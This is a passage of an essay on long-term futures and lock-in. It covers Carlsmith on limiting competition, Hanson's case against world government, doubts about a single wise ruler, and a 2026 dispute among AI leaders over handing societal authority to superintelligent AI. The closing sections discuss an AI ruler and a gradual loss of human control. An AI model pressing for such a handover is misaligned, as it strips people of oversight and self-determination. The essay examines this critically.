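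A world like that might have plenty of open-ended change. Someone who values novelty of any kind should welcome it, but most people who value novelty want somebody to enjoy the results. Carlsmith wouldn't risk unlimited competition because he thinks it could plausibly be terrible.

He therefore thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, at least against locust-like values. But the limits also worry him, and he compares them to the myth of Cronus, who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. To prevent anyone from creating locusts, an authority would have to watch which minds people make and what those minds want. It could easily become totalitarian, or end learning and exploration.

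A member of the audience suggested permitting every value except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values were dangerous. Little variety would then be lost. But if dishonesty or recklessness also gives a lasting advantage, the list of forbidden values grows, and an order that began by banning conquest ends up deciding what its people may care about.

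### Hanson against world government

One of Bostrom's arguments for a singleton comes from a model by Robin Hanson. In the model, rival colonists race through space and burn up resources they could all have used if they had gone more slowly. Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent the race. Hanson nevertheless opposes world government.

He has argued on his blog that large, complicated systems tend to rot. Old software becomes harder to change with every addition, until someone replaces it. Companies and empires decay in a similar way and younger rivals take over, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it. Bostrom similarly concedes that a state with a ruinous economy may lose people to its neighbours or copy their reforms, while a singleton that goes bad ruins the whole civilisation.

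Hanson also compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month, and who dies if that mood is ever suicidal. To have a 90% chance of living eighty-three years, or about a thousand months, she needs the risk of a suicidal mood each month to be below about one in 9,500. Separate nations rarely share a mood, so a disastrous one is less likely to destroy them all.

These two objections apply to different kinds of singleton. One with permanently fixed values would be less prone to sudden shifts in attitude, but would find it harder to fix anything that had deteriorated. One that could revise its values could make those repairs, though its own reasoning might also lead it to a fatal decision. A government that let its regions differ would reduce both dangers, if the centre actually left them alone.

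He also expects a world government to forbid travel to other stars, because distant colonies would escape its control and might return as rivals. If he is right, a singleton founded to save the resources of space might never use them, and this would sacrifice far more variety than any rule about life on Earth.

In *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson traces the wish for such control to small foraging bands, which used shared norms to stop coalitions within the band from competing in ways that threatened its values. He sees the same attitude in futurists who want governance to protect human values from capitalism. This may explain the idea's appeal, but a fear can have ancient origins and still be justified, as fear of snakes sometimes is.

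### Whether a single good ruler would be enough

Some people would accept a permanent ruler if he were wise. A Forethought essay discusses the possibility that most people, given good conditions and enough reflection, would work out what makes a future good and want to bring it about. If so, a global dictator might too, and he would have the power to create a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the value it could have. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

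Forethought doubts that people with different values will keep agreeing about what is good. They agree today about health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who values only pleasure may want to become a being in undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify a person who values achieving her aims. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

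A ruler with superintelligent advisers may also never ask them whether his aims are mistaken. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook, and they want help carrying it out. An objective moral truth, if there is one, may be so strange that he would refuse to act on it. If there isn't, nothing guarantees that he will reach the same conclusions as anyone else who reflects on what to value.

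In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that the struggle for absolute power selects for bad rulers, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He also thinks that people improve their values partly by dealing with others who can contradict them, and that a supreme ruler has nobody who can.

But sharing power doesn't automatically produce a better result. Suppose one person in a thousand would end up with the right values and act on them. A ruler chosen at random, who controls all the resources, has a 0.1% chance of being such a person. If a million people share power equally, about a thousand of them will have the right values, and together they will control about 0.1% of the resources. If value depends only on how many resources those people control, the two arrangements are equally good on average.

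The possibility of trade favours sharing. In Forethought's example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life keep the Milky Way, and a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible gets all the other galaxies within reach. Both get nearly everything they wanted. But bargaining also allows threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who do care give up their resources. And if superintelligence makes unbreakable contracts possible, a division of the galaxies would also be a lock-in, binding descendants who no longer shared their ancestors' values.

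The ruler could also be a machine. In the November Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a dispute among AI companies about this. She wrote that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. She quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

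Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency". He opposes letting AI govern society, which he distinguished from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

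Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but a society could cross the line without voting to. A city that lets AI drive its buses can hire drivers again the next year. MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions as they come to trust AI advisers. If those decisions eventually include how to run the courts, the budget and the army, people may no longer know how to do these jobs or have the power to take them back.
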